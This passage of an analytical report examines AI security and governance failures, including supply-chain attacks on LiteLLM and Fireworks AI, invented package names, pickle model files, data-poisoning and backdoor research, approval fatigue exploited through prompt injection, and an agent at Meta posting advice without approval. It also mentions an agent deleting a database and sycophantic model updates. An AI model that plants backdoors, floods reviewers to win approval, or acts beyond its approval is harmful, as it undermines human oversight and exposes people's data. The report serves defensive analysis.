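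An AI agent at Meta posted advice, and a person who acted on it exposed data. The agent's ability to post without approval was a design weakness. Acting on the advice without checking it was an operational weakness, and would have been just as dangerous if a colleague had written the advice. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary, calls the agent "rogue", which overstates its part in the exposure because it only posted text.

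This was not a case of shadow AI either, because Meta had approved the tool, as The Hacker News' *Why "Shady AI" is Security's Next Big Governance Problem* (2026) points out. Approval determines who may use a tool, but employees still have to decide how far to trust each answer. If Meta had required a second person to confirm any change to data access, it would have had a chance to catch the error, whatever its source.

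### Which of these failures could an attacker use?

Most of these failures happened without an attacker, but several involve weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

| Failure | What happened | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Harm to users, without an attacker | Rate answers in bulk to influence later training |
| Grok, February and May 2025 | Unauthorised changes, in February by an employee | Use the same gap as an insider, or with a stolen staff credential |
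| Grok, July 2025 | A faulty update by xAI | Write hateful posts for Grok to imitate |
| Anthropic's training environments | Lost training time; harm outside the company unproven | Supply an environment with a hidden loophole |
| Approval fatigue | Problems with users' files, without an attacker | Hide a harmful command among routine requests |
| Meta's agent | Exposure of data to employees, without an attacker | Plant bad advice where an agent or employee will read it |

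The missing barrier at xAI is the easiest weakness to exploit, because anyone with the right access could have changed what Grok told the public. The May change was arguably an attack from inside the company, since someone deliberately evaded a control. Manipulating GPT-4o through its feedback buttons would be much harder, because one person's ratings would have little effect among millions, and OpenAI mentions no attempt to do so in its account.

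Approval fatigue helps attackers mainly when combined with prompt injection. A planted instruction may cause an agent to propose a harmful command, and the user's approval is then the last defence. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, about 19 in 20 users would approve such a command if it appeared late in a long session. Attackers can also tire a reviewer by generating many harmless requests first, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* notes that researchers have documented such flooding attacks.

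### Does stricter review slow down safety fixes?

Engineers who object to stricter review point out that it also delays repairs, and the GPT-4o case supports them. OpenAI edited the system prompt on Sunday night, which protected users while the full rollback was still a day or more away. If company rules had required a week of testing for every prompt change, people would have spent that week using the faulty model.

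The xAI failures in February and May, however, called for a much lighter check, in which a second person must read and approve a change before it goes live. If this took 15 minutes, even at night, it would have added about half of one percent to the roughly two days between the end of OpenAI's rollout and its emergency edit. The objection, though strong against slow tests for urgent repairs, is therefore weak against a quick second review.

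Companies can also give riskier changes more scrutiny. Restoring an earlier version needs less testing than releasing a new one, because the earlier version has already served users. A developer can remove a suspect training environment at once and examine it later, but needs approval to add a new one. This protects reviewers from approval fatigue, because they spend their time on the changes most likely to do damage.

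Urgent repairs still need some checking, as Knight Capital's engineers found when their hurried fix made the fault worse. OpenAI spent about 24 hours on its rollback, partly to avoid introducing new problems. Practising a rollback before release would let staff find such problems without time pressure.

Anthropic's freeze held up every change to its production environments for a month, presumably including the addition of new environments meant to make its models safer. The company suspects that its work on environments prevented more serious incidents. Its experiment with the 80 faulty environments makes that plausible, but nobody knows how the same models would have turned out without the freeze.

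## How do outside software, data, models and suppliers bring in risk?

AI systems take in software packages, model files and training data from outside, and any of these may be faulty or tampered with, even if an organisation reviews every change its own staff make. Organisations also give suppliers access to their data and accounts. An organisation can check a package before installing it but can rarely inspect a supplier's daily security, so with suppliers it depends more on limiting what they hold and what they can access.

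### A tampered package: LiteLLM and Mercor

LiteLLM, the program that passes a company's requests to several model providers, is also a package that programmers build into their own software. On 24 March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP published two tampered versions on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages. The added code collected credentials from machines that installed either version. LiteLLM's maintainers believed the group had obtained their publishing credential through Trivy, a security scanner that ran automatically on their code. The group had tampered with Trivy days earlier.

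Programmers download LiteLLM millions of times a day, according to the security firm Snyk, cited in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Malicious code in LiteLLM was removed within hours of its discovery, but it had already reached Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

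Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records, and published samples. In early April it was still unclear how the gang had obtained the data. Researchers at Wiz thought that TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$, so the tampered package was probably the route, though this was not proven.

Removing the package did not end the harm, because a stolen credential works until its owner cancels it. The design-software company Autodesk reports that security researchers found data from the LiteLLM attack on the dark web in August, five months later.

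The tampered packages could have exposed Mercor even if its own code had no flaws. A company that waited a week before installing any new version of a package would have avoided them. Waiting works only if someone else finds the tampering in the meantime, and it also delays security fixes, so a company that does this needs a faster way to install urgent ones.

### Package names that models invent

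Language models sometimes write code that calls for a package that doesn't exist. Usually the installation fails and the programmer notices. But if an attacker has registered the invented name on a public index, the installation succeeds and brings in the attacker's code.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) measured how often models create this opportunity by naming packages that do not exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples and checked the package names against the public indexes. The models invented 205,474 different names. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for models with downloadable weights. At the lower rate, a program that uses 20 packages would contain about one invented name.

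An attacker also needs to know which names to register, which is easier if models produce the same invented names repeatedly. The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker could therefore find many of the useful names by asking a model for code.

These rates are for models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4 Turbo, and current models may do much better. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) found that models with higher scores on a standard coding test tended to invent fewer packages. The rate also varied with the programming language and how specific the request was. Neither study measured how often people installed an attacker's package as a result.

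Coding agents can make the problem worse by installing packages themselves, without a programmer who might notice a strange name. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, reported that a made-up JavaScript package name had spread to 237 code repositories through written instructions for agents. He registered the name before an attacker could. Such a name can cause harm without a model inventing it again, because agents read it in instructions that people have copied from one another.

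Software can recommend extensions (add-ons) that are missing from the index it uses, even when no model invented their names. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* describes code editors, including Cursor and Windsurf, that inherited a list of recommended extensions from Microsoft's editor. These editors fetch extensions from a different index, Open VSX, which lacked some of the recommended ones. According to the security firm Koi, anyone could have claimed the missing extensions' names there.

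Checking that a package exists is a weak defence, because the attacker's package also exists. Allowing only packages the company has already approved works better, though programmers then have to wait for approval when they need a new one.

### Model files and abandoned account names

A downloaded model is a file of numbers, but some file formats can also carry a program. Python's pickle format stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and the computer follows them when it loads the file. A malicious model file can therefore take over a machine before anyone uses the model. A newer format, safetensors, stores only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them.

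*PickleBall* (Kellas, Christou and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of the popular models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of AI models, still used the older pickle format. Users can restrict what a pickle file may do, but 15% of these models then failed to load. Scanners for malicious files missed some and flagged harmless ones.

A safe file format doesn't ensure that a model comes from the right person. Programs usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by its account name and model name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, showed that after an owner deleted an account, a stranger could register the same account name and upload a different model under it. Programs that still used the old name would then load the stranger's file. Unit 42 demonstrated this on Google's and Microsoft's AI platforms, whose catalogues had listed models from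 deleted accounts. Google began to scan its catalogue daily for models without an owner.

Salesforce's trusted list had the same weakness because it still contained an expired web domain. In both cases the organisation trusted a name after its owner had given it up. A company can protect itself by keeping its own copy of a model or by requesting one exact version, identified by a fingerprint of its contents. It then has to check for corrected versions itself.

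Attackers could also target the hub that hosts models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an intrusion in July 2026 involved unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but that there was no evidence anyone had altered public models or datasets.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also influence a model by adding material to its training data, which is called data poisoning. One aim is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase or image sets off. This is possible when the data has poor provenance, meaning the developer cannot show where each item came from or whether it has changed since someone checked it.

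In 2023, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that outsiders could tamper with real datasets cheaply. Large image collections such as LAION-400M were lists of web addresses from which each developer downloaded the images. Some of the domains on the list had expired, and anyone who bought one could serve every later developer different images from those the list's compilers had seen. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought enough domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Earlier experiments had planted backdoors in image models by tampering with that small a share of the training data.

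Their other method exploits the timing of Wikipedia's periodic copies, which developers often use as training data. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before an article is copied stays in that copy permanently. Wikipedia copied its articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could have timed edits this way. The researchers estimated that such an attacker could have altered about 6.5% of the articles. They did not poison either source themselves.

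Developers can counter the image attack by publishing a fingerprint of each image with its address and discarding any download that doesn't match. This also discards images that a website has merely resized. Wikipedia could counter badly timed edits by copying articles in random order or by holding each copy back until editors have had time to correct it.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data to poison a model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. The researchers trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training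 adjusts), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random words. These documents were meant to plant a backdoor, which worked if the model produced gibberish after the phrase and normal text without it.

The attack was unreliable with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked on models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

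| Model size | Training text, in tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents (about 420,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The experiment is strong evidence on what it measured, because the researchers trained several models for each combination of size and poison and kept everything else the same. In their tests of fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training on selected examples, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data.

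The results may not extend to the much bigger models that leading developers train, or to harmful behaviours such as writing insecure code for particular customers, which are harder to plant than gibberish. Later training might also weaken a backdoor. The most important limitation is that the researchers put the documents into the training data themselves. A real attacker could publish 250 web pages but would not know whether a developer had collected them or filtered them out.

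A small organisation that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand examples may face the more practical risk. If it downloads those examples from a stranger's account, the stranger can include malicious ones without having to get past anyone's filter.

### The Fireworks AI breaches

Suppliers can also cause harm through the data and keys that customers entrust to them. AI companies' suppliers include inference providers that run models, data firms such as Mercor, and testing firms such as Irregular, which works on cyber evaluations. Several suppliers lost customers' data or keys in 2025 and 2026, and the breaches at Fireworks AI had the widest documented effects.

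Fireworks runs AI models with downloadable weights for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes what happened, based on the companies' notices. The intruder had reached the settings of evaluation jobs, which customers use to test their models. Those settings contained API keys and tokens. Fireworks' first bulletin said it had no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models, datasets or inference traffic.

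The second breach came through one of Fireworks' suppliers. On 23 October an attacker broke into a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day used that access to run an unauthorised program on them. The attacker obtained tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to an unnamed person quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

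On 9 November Fireworks published a much longer list of losses, including billing records and, for a limited number of customers, secrets, datasets and unfinished model weights. Fireworks linked the activity to a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to models, a practice known as LLMjacking (Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

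Fireworks still had no evidence that customers' live prompts or the models' answers had leaked. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, reports that its inference service keeps neither by default. The attackers took stored datasets and keys, which the policy on live requests did not cover, though a customer might have read that policy as a promise that Fireworks held nothing worth stealing.

The three customers that have published details each gave Fireworks something different.

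| Customer | What Fireworks had | What the attacker obtained | Reported extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Access to cloud storage that Uber had set up for it | Images of driving licences, with names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers | 149,346 people |
| Notion | Transcripts of users' chats with Notion's AI | Some of the transcripts, mostly without names | Under 1% of workspaces |
| Cursor | A key to storage containing records of coding-agent sessions | Session records, then data from tools that Cursor's staff used | Session records of under 0.05% of users; up to 5,000 people may have received a tampered extension |

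#### Uber

Uber had alerts for unauthorised access to the storage it had created for Fireworks, but the intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials, so "no alerts were triggered", as quoted in Slashdot's *Uber Says Hackers Stole Info On Nearly 150K Driver's Licenses* (2026). An alert on unusual behaviour, such as a login from an unfamiliar network or a sudden bulk download, might have caught the theft. The credentials opened no other Uber systems, according to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026), so the separate storage limited the damage.

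The dates suggest that a faster warning could have helped more. Fireworks discovered the misuse on 6 October, the intruder reached Uber's data on 7 October, and Uber cut the connection after Fireworks told it on 9 October. The licences would probably have been safe if Fireworks had cancelled every internal credential on the first day, or warned customers at once so that they could cut their connections. But Fireworks may not have known that day which credentials the intruder held. Uber's investigation established only on 13 October that someone had used them on its data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026).

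Early reports understated the number of victims. In *Uber drivers' licence data stolen in Fireworks AI hack*, Stan (2026) counted 7,870 people from notices in three states (3,430 in South Carolina, 2,567 in Massachusetts and 1,873 in Rhode Island) and expected the total to rise. Uber's filing in Oregon later gave the full figure of 149,346, about 19 times as many.

#### Notion

Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, used Fireworks to run models and to sort chats by topic for a feature called Insights. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion that intruders had reached a small set of its data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning, and the day after that it deleted everything it had stored at Fireworks.

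On 6 November Fireworks said that customer data might be involved after all. Two days later it confirmed which dataset was affected. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that the dataset contained chat transcripts. For the vast majority of affected workspaces, nothing attached to a chat identified its author or workspace. That reduces the harm considerably, but a chat can still identify its author if they typed a name, a client's details or a password. Notion advised affected customers to replace any credentials they had pasted into its AI.

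Notion acted before it knew it had lost anything important. This was sensible, because Fireworks' early findings twice proved incomplete. But deleting the data on 4 November could not recover copies the attackers already had.

#### Cursor

Cursor, the company behind the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database, had given Fireworks a read-only key to a storage area for sharing data. The files there were records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025, from users whose settings let Cursor train models on the sessions. A few files contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove.

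The attacker used those credentials to get into software services that Cursor's staff used, and from there reached old source code, customer support messages and more credentials (Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*). One of the stolen credentials allowed changes to Cursor's extension store. On 29 October the attacker replaced Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the store with a tampered copy.

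The copy was available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 people may have received it. It tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to their computers. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, part of this failed on most machines because the copy lacked administrator rights, but it still sent the attacker information about the machine. Neither Anthropic's own version nor the public index it came from was affected.

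Read-only access stopped the attacker from altering the session records, but the limit applied only to the storage area. Anyone who could read the files could still use the passwords in them elsewhere. Scanning the files for credentials before sharing them would probably have stopped the attack at its first step. Cursor has since extended this scanning and, where its suppliers allow it, restricted keys to specific networks so that a stolen key does not work from other networks.

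Cursor traced the start of the incident to Fireworks but acknowledged that it involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate". Under the sorting test, the exposed key is a dependency weakness. The leftover passwords are Cursor's own operational weakness, and switching to another supplier would not have fixed it.

#### What remains unknown

Fireworks has not explained how the attacker first obtained its internal credentials or said how many customers lost data, beyond calling the number limited. Its notice of 9 November attributes the first breach to the LLMjacking group, but Claims Journal found no information in it about who was behind the second. David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused the losses at all three customers. The published dates clearly tie only the theft from Uber to the first breach, and the other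 two thefts could have come from either.

Stan also found it unclear why an inference provider had access to driving licences. Uber may have used a model to read the images, but neither company has confirmed this. Knowing the reason would show whether Fireworks needed lasting access to the images or only brief access to each one. No public account shows that anyone has used the stolen licences for fraud, though fraud can come years after a theft.

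### Access through an employee's tool: Vercel

Companies don't always know which suppliers have access to their systems. Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, announced a breach in April 2026 that began at Context.ai, a small maker of AI office software. Context.ai said Vercel was not a business customer, but that at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted the product broad permissions.

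Attackers who had broken into Context.ai used that connection to take over the employee's Google account. They then reached some of Vercel's internal systems and read settings that customers had stored with Vercel, some of which contained keys and passwords. Customers could mark a setting as sensitive, which prevented anyone from reading it back, but the attackers could read unmarked settings.

The path ran from Vercel's customers through Vercel and one of its employees to a company most of those customers had never heard of. None of them could have found it by examining Vercel's contracts. Vercel could have changed a setting to require an administrator's approval before any outside app connected to a work account. It could also have treated every stored value as sensitive unless a customer chose otherwise.

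Vercel (2026) published its first notice on 19 April and closed the incident on 16 October, after finishing all its repairs. The software packages that Vercel publishes for other programmers were not compromised. Tampering with them could have spread the damage much further, as happened with LiteLLM.

### Access through a contractor: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a limited group of organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws. Bloomberg reported later that month that a few members of a private online forum had been using it since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and had legitimate access to some of Anthropic's models. The forum members guessed the new model's online location from the pattern of Anthropic's earlier ones, partly using information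 from the Mercor breach.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. According to Bloomberg, the group that obtained the access wanted to try out new models, not to attack anyone. That account comes from the group itself, so it is weak evidence of everything the group did with the access.

Anthropic's restriction on who could use the model depended on the security of the contractor's environment. A guessable address is harmless if the system checks whether each user may use that particular model, but here, being inside the contractor's environment was apparently enough to get access. Details leaked from Mercor reportedly made the address easier to guess, which shows how a leak at one supplier can weaken security at another.

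### When many firms rely on one supplier

Concentration means that many organisations depend on the same supplier. It may not change their average losses, but it may make them much more likely to suffer losses at the same time.

Suppose 100 firms each lose $1 million if their AI supplier suffers a breach, and each supplier has a 2% chance of a breach each year. In one arrangement, every firm has its own supplier, and breaches are independent. In the other, all 100 firms share one supplier, so a breach hits all of them.

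| Each year | 100 separate suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total loss | $2 million | $2 million |
| Chance that at least one firm is hit | 87% | 2% |
| Chance that ten or more firms are hit | About 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Largest plausible loss | A few million dollars | $100 million |

An individual firm has the same 2% risk either way, so it has little reason to care. An insurer that covers all 100 firms has good reason to care, because it must be able to pay $100 million at once. The public does too if the firms are hospitals or banks. Simultaneous losses can also cost each firm more, since all the victims need the same few investigators in the same week.

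The example exaggerates by assuming that a breach at a shared supplier reaches every customer. Fireworks had more than 10,000 customers and reports that a limited number lost secrets or datasets. How far a breach spreads depends on how well the supplier separates its customers from one another. If a breach reached only five of the 100 firms, the largest loss would be $5 million.

Concentration may also raise the chance of an attack, which the example holds constant. A thief who breaks into a supplier may find hundreds of companies' keys instead of one company's. Braintrust, whose software helps companies test and monitor their AI systems, told customers in May 2026 to replace the keys they had stored with it after an intruder got into one of its cloud accounts (Paganini (2026), in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*).

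Being able to leave a supplier quickly reduces the damage. Notion disconnected Fireworks within a day and had to turn off Insights, while Cursor moved all its model traffic elsewhere. A firm whose whole product depended on one provider might have had to choose between staying connected to a breached supplier and shutting down.

### Is a specialist supplier safer than working in-house?

Defenders of outsourcing argue that a specialist can afford full-time security staff, while a small company that runs its own models may have nobody monitoring them. The open Ollama servers support this argument, since some owners had apparently missed intruders for months. Fireworks, by contrast, detected the second intrusion the day it happened, according to 杨. Owners of unmonitored servers also rarely disclose what they lost, so breaches at suppliers are probably over-represented in the news.

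The argument holds for an individual firm if the specialist is safer. Suppose the shared supplier in the example has a 1% chance of a breach each year, while firms that do the work themselves have a 2% chance each. Outsourcing halves each firm's risk and cuts the expected total loss from $2 million to $1 million. But it also creates a 1% yearly chance that all 100 firms are hit together, which was very unlikely before. If simultaneous breaches cost each firm twice as much, the expected total loss is $2 million again, the same as without outsourcing.

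A company that runs its own models still depends on outside suppliers, because it installs packages such as LiteLLM and downloads weights from a hub. But it avoids exposing its customers' data to another business and that business's staff and suppliers. Fireworks' customers, for example, were exposed to a cloud company that few of them would have known about.

No published comparison seems to settle whether specialists are breached less often than similar firms that run their own models, and the few well-documented breaches are not enough to settle it. Either way, a company can reduce its losses by giving its suppliers less information. Intruders who broke into Mixpanel, a web analytics company that OpenAI used, got no further than Mixpanel's own systems. Mixpanel held details such as names and e-mail addresses but no chats, passwords or API keys, so the intruders could not move on to OpenAI's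 systems the way Cursor's attacker had moved on from Fireworks.

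## When do management decisions create the vulnerability?

A management decision can create a vulnerability in four ways. It can leave nobody responsible for a risk, permit the harm in a written rule, set a poor or vague threshold for action, or favour speed over checks. Engineers cannot remove such a vulnerability by correcting code or settings, because someone with authority has to change the decision.

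### A test car and no safety manager

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's operator, an employee, sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

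The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it treated her as a new object with no past positions, so it never predicted her path. It also could not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed the software to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and then to use emergency braking only if it could still prevent the crash.

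Uber trained its operators to look out for people crossing roads in this way, which shows that it expected them to. It relied on the operator to compensate for a known gap in the software, but it was nobody's sole job to assess whether one person could do that. The group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also its safety manager, so the same person was responsible for keeping the tests running and for judging whether they were too dangerous.

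The lack of an owner affected how Uber supervised its operators. Uber banned them from using phones and had installed cameras facing them, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed the recordings of the operator in the crash. Uber could have seen the problem from those 18 cases before the crash, so this criticism does not depend on hindsight.

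State officials did not take responsibility for the risk either. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing self-driving cars with a person inside. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that state bodies had collected no safety information from developers. By then, Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, most of them minor.

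### More cars with fewer people in them

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to note unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to record and gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that this was an operational decision that let it increase the number of test cars. The same staff could now run up to twice as many. But the remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and she had no colleague beside her who might have objected to her phone use.

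Uber also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid possible interference between the two companies' radars. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, later recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Each of these decisions had a reason, but together they left one distracted person as the only effective safeguard. The gains from running more cars were immediate and easy to count, whereas the main benefit of a second operator, preventing a crash, would have been hard to see. Uber's bonuses had a similar bias. The operator received one for the last quarter of 2017 based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which directly measures attention to the road. OpenAI faced a comparable imbalance when it released its flattering GPT-4o update, because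 its test results were favourable and the only evidence against release was its testers' vague unease.

Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, with two operators in each car. It switched on Volvo's braking system and moved its own radars to a different frequency. It also set up an independent safety department and installed cameras that alert a supervisor when an operator looks away. These changes were feasible, though testing became much slower. When the NTSB published its report, Uber was still limiting its cars to 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop.

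The evidence about the braking is stronger than the evidence about the missing safety division, because Thatcham could repeat the crash with the braking system on, while nobody can test what a safety manager would have changed at Uber in 2017. That manager might have kept the second operator, or might have accepted the same arguments for removing the role.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

A company's rules can themselves permit harm, unlike in the Uber case, where the operator broke a company rule. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", that allowed chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. PC Gamer reports that the document also allowed statements demeaning people for characteristics such as race, and let chatbots invent information if they added a disclaimer.

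The document, which ran to more than 200 pages, told staff and contractors which answers to treat as acceptable when they built and trained Meta's chatbots. According to the Reuters article that Global News carried, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved it. A contractor who accepted a romantic reply to a child would therefore have followed the rules, and a tester who checked that reply against them would have passed it, however carefully they both worked.

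Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages on children after Reuters asked about them. A representative called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta prohibits content that sexualises children. If so, Meta had two contradictory rules, and its contractors had to guess which one applied. Meta did not comment on the passage about race.

The list of approvers shows who signed off on the standards but not how the passage got through. They may have read it and accepted it, or approved 200 pages without reading every example. If they accepted it, Meta needed approvers with better judgement. If they missed it, a child-safety specialist required to approve every passage about children would probably have caught it. In a letter to Meta, US Senator Edward Markey called the inclusion of the passage "inexplicable" and pointed out that Meta purportedly bars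 children from its platforms, although its standards gave examples involving them.

In Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling material and one that produces it. Meta had long written rules about what its users may post. The user is responsible for writing a post those rules allow, but when a chatbot follows a similar rule, Meta's own product writes the words.

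The document is strong evidence of what Meta permitted but much weaker evidence of harm, because it doesn't record how many children had such conversations. Deleting the passage may not have changed models that Meta had trained while it was in force.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people at her home and a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence, but it had not told the police.

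OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether to report it to the police. OpenAI's threshold was "credible and imminent planning", and the company had not identified any. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI has to protect the privacy of the vast majority of users, who use ChatGPT responsibly.

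The attack came eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent. In that case, the threshold was at fault, and more diligent reviewers would have made the same decision. But TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff debated whether to contact the Canadian police. Some of them may have read the threshold differently or thought it was wrong.

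OpenAI had loosened its criteria by the time O'Leary wrote, 16 days after the attack. The new criteria take into account that a user planning violence may never tell ChatGPT the target, means and timing. O'Leary says that OpenAI would report the same account if it discovered it today. She also says that work on the criteria began "several months ago", so OpenAI may already have been using the new ones before the attack. If so, reviewing the accounts it had already banned might have led it to call the police, but the letter mentions no such review. Paradox.ai left a similar gap when it tightened its password rules but did not apply them to an old account.

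The ban achieved little because the attacker opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting people who return after a ban, but it found this account only after her name became public.

#### Who made the decision?

People who were at the school, victims' families and the province of British Columbia are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco. Their complaints differ on who decided not to call the police, and all of these accounts remain allegations.

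Some of the suits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked recommendations to alert the police. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that OpenAI denies this. The province alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who wanted to contact the police. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) traces that claim to whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. If either allegation is true, part of the problem was that the people who assessed the danger lacked the authority to act on their assessment.

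On 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits. It argues that it has no "special duty to warn" like a psychotherapist's when a patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It also says that ChatGPT refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT helped her plan the attack. OpenAI accuses them of quoting her conversations selectively.

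Outsiders have had little way to check either side's account. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that OpenAI refused to give the province the chat history. The Canadian Press (2026) reports in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* that on 3 December the judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed and allowed only narrow redactions.

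Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI did not alert the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports. The court will decide whether OpenAI had a legal duty to warn anyone, but its threshold for alerting the police could have been a bad one even if it had no such duty.

A report to the police might not have prevented the attack. NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) says that officers had visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. The plaintiffs argue that officers with this history would have taken a warning from OpenAI seriously. That is plausible, but the attack happened despite the earlier police intervention.

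#### What a lower threshold costs

A company that reports more accounts will also report more people who would never have hurt anyone. As an invented example, suppose a company's software flags 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of their owners later attack someone. A strict reporting threshold requires a stated target, means and date, while a loose one requires only a pattern of worrying conversations.

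| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts reported to the police | 50 | 1,000 |
| Future attackers reported | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Other people reported | 48 | 993 |

Under the loose threshold, police learn about five more attackers, but they also receive the names and private conversations of 945 more people who would have harmed nobody. With 20 times as many reports to read, officers might also give each one less attention. Reasonable managers could disagree about which threshold is better, but they need estimates like these to choose responsibly, and O'Leary's letter gives none for OpenAI.

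### Shadow AI

OpenAI's managers knew about the account, but in many organisations managers don't know which AI tools their staff use. Shadow AI, the use of AI tools without the organisation's approval, begins with an employee's choice but persists because management has no inventory of the tools in use and no workable way to approve new ones.

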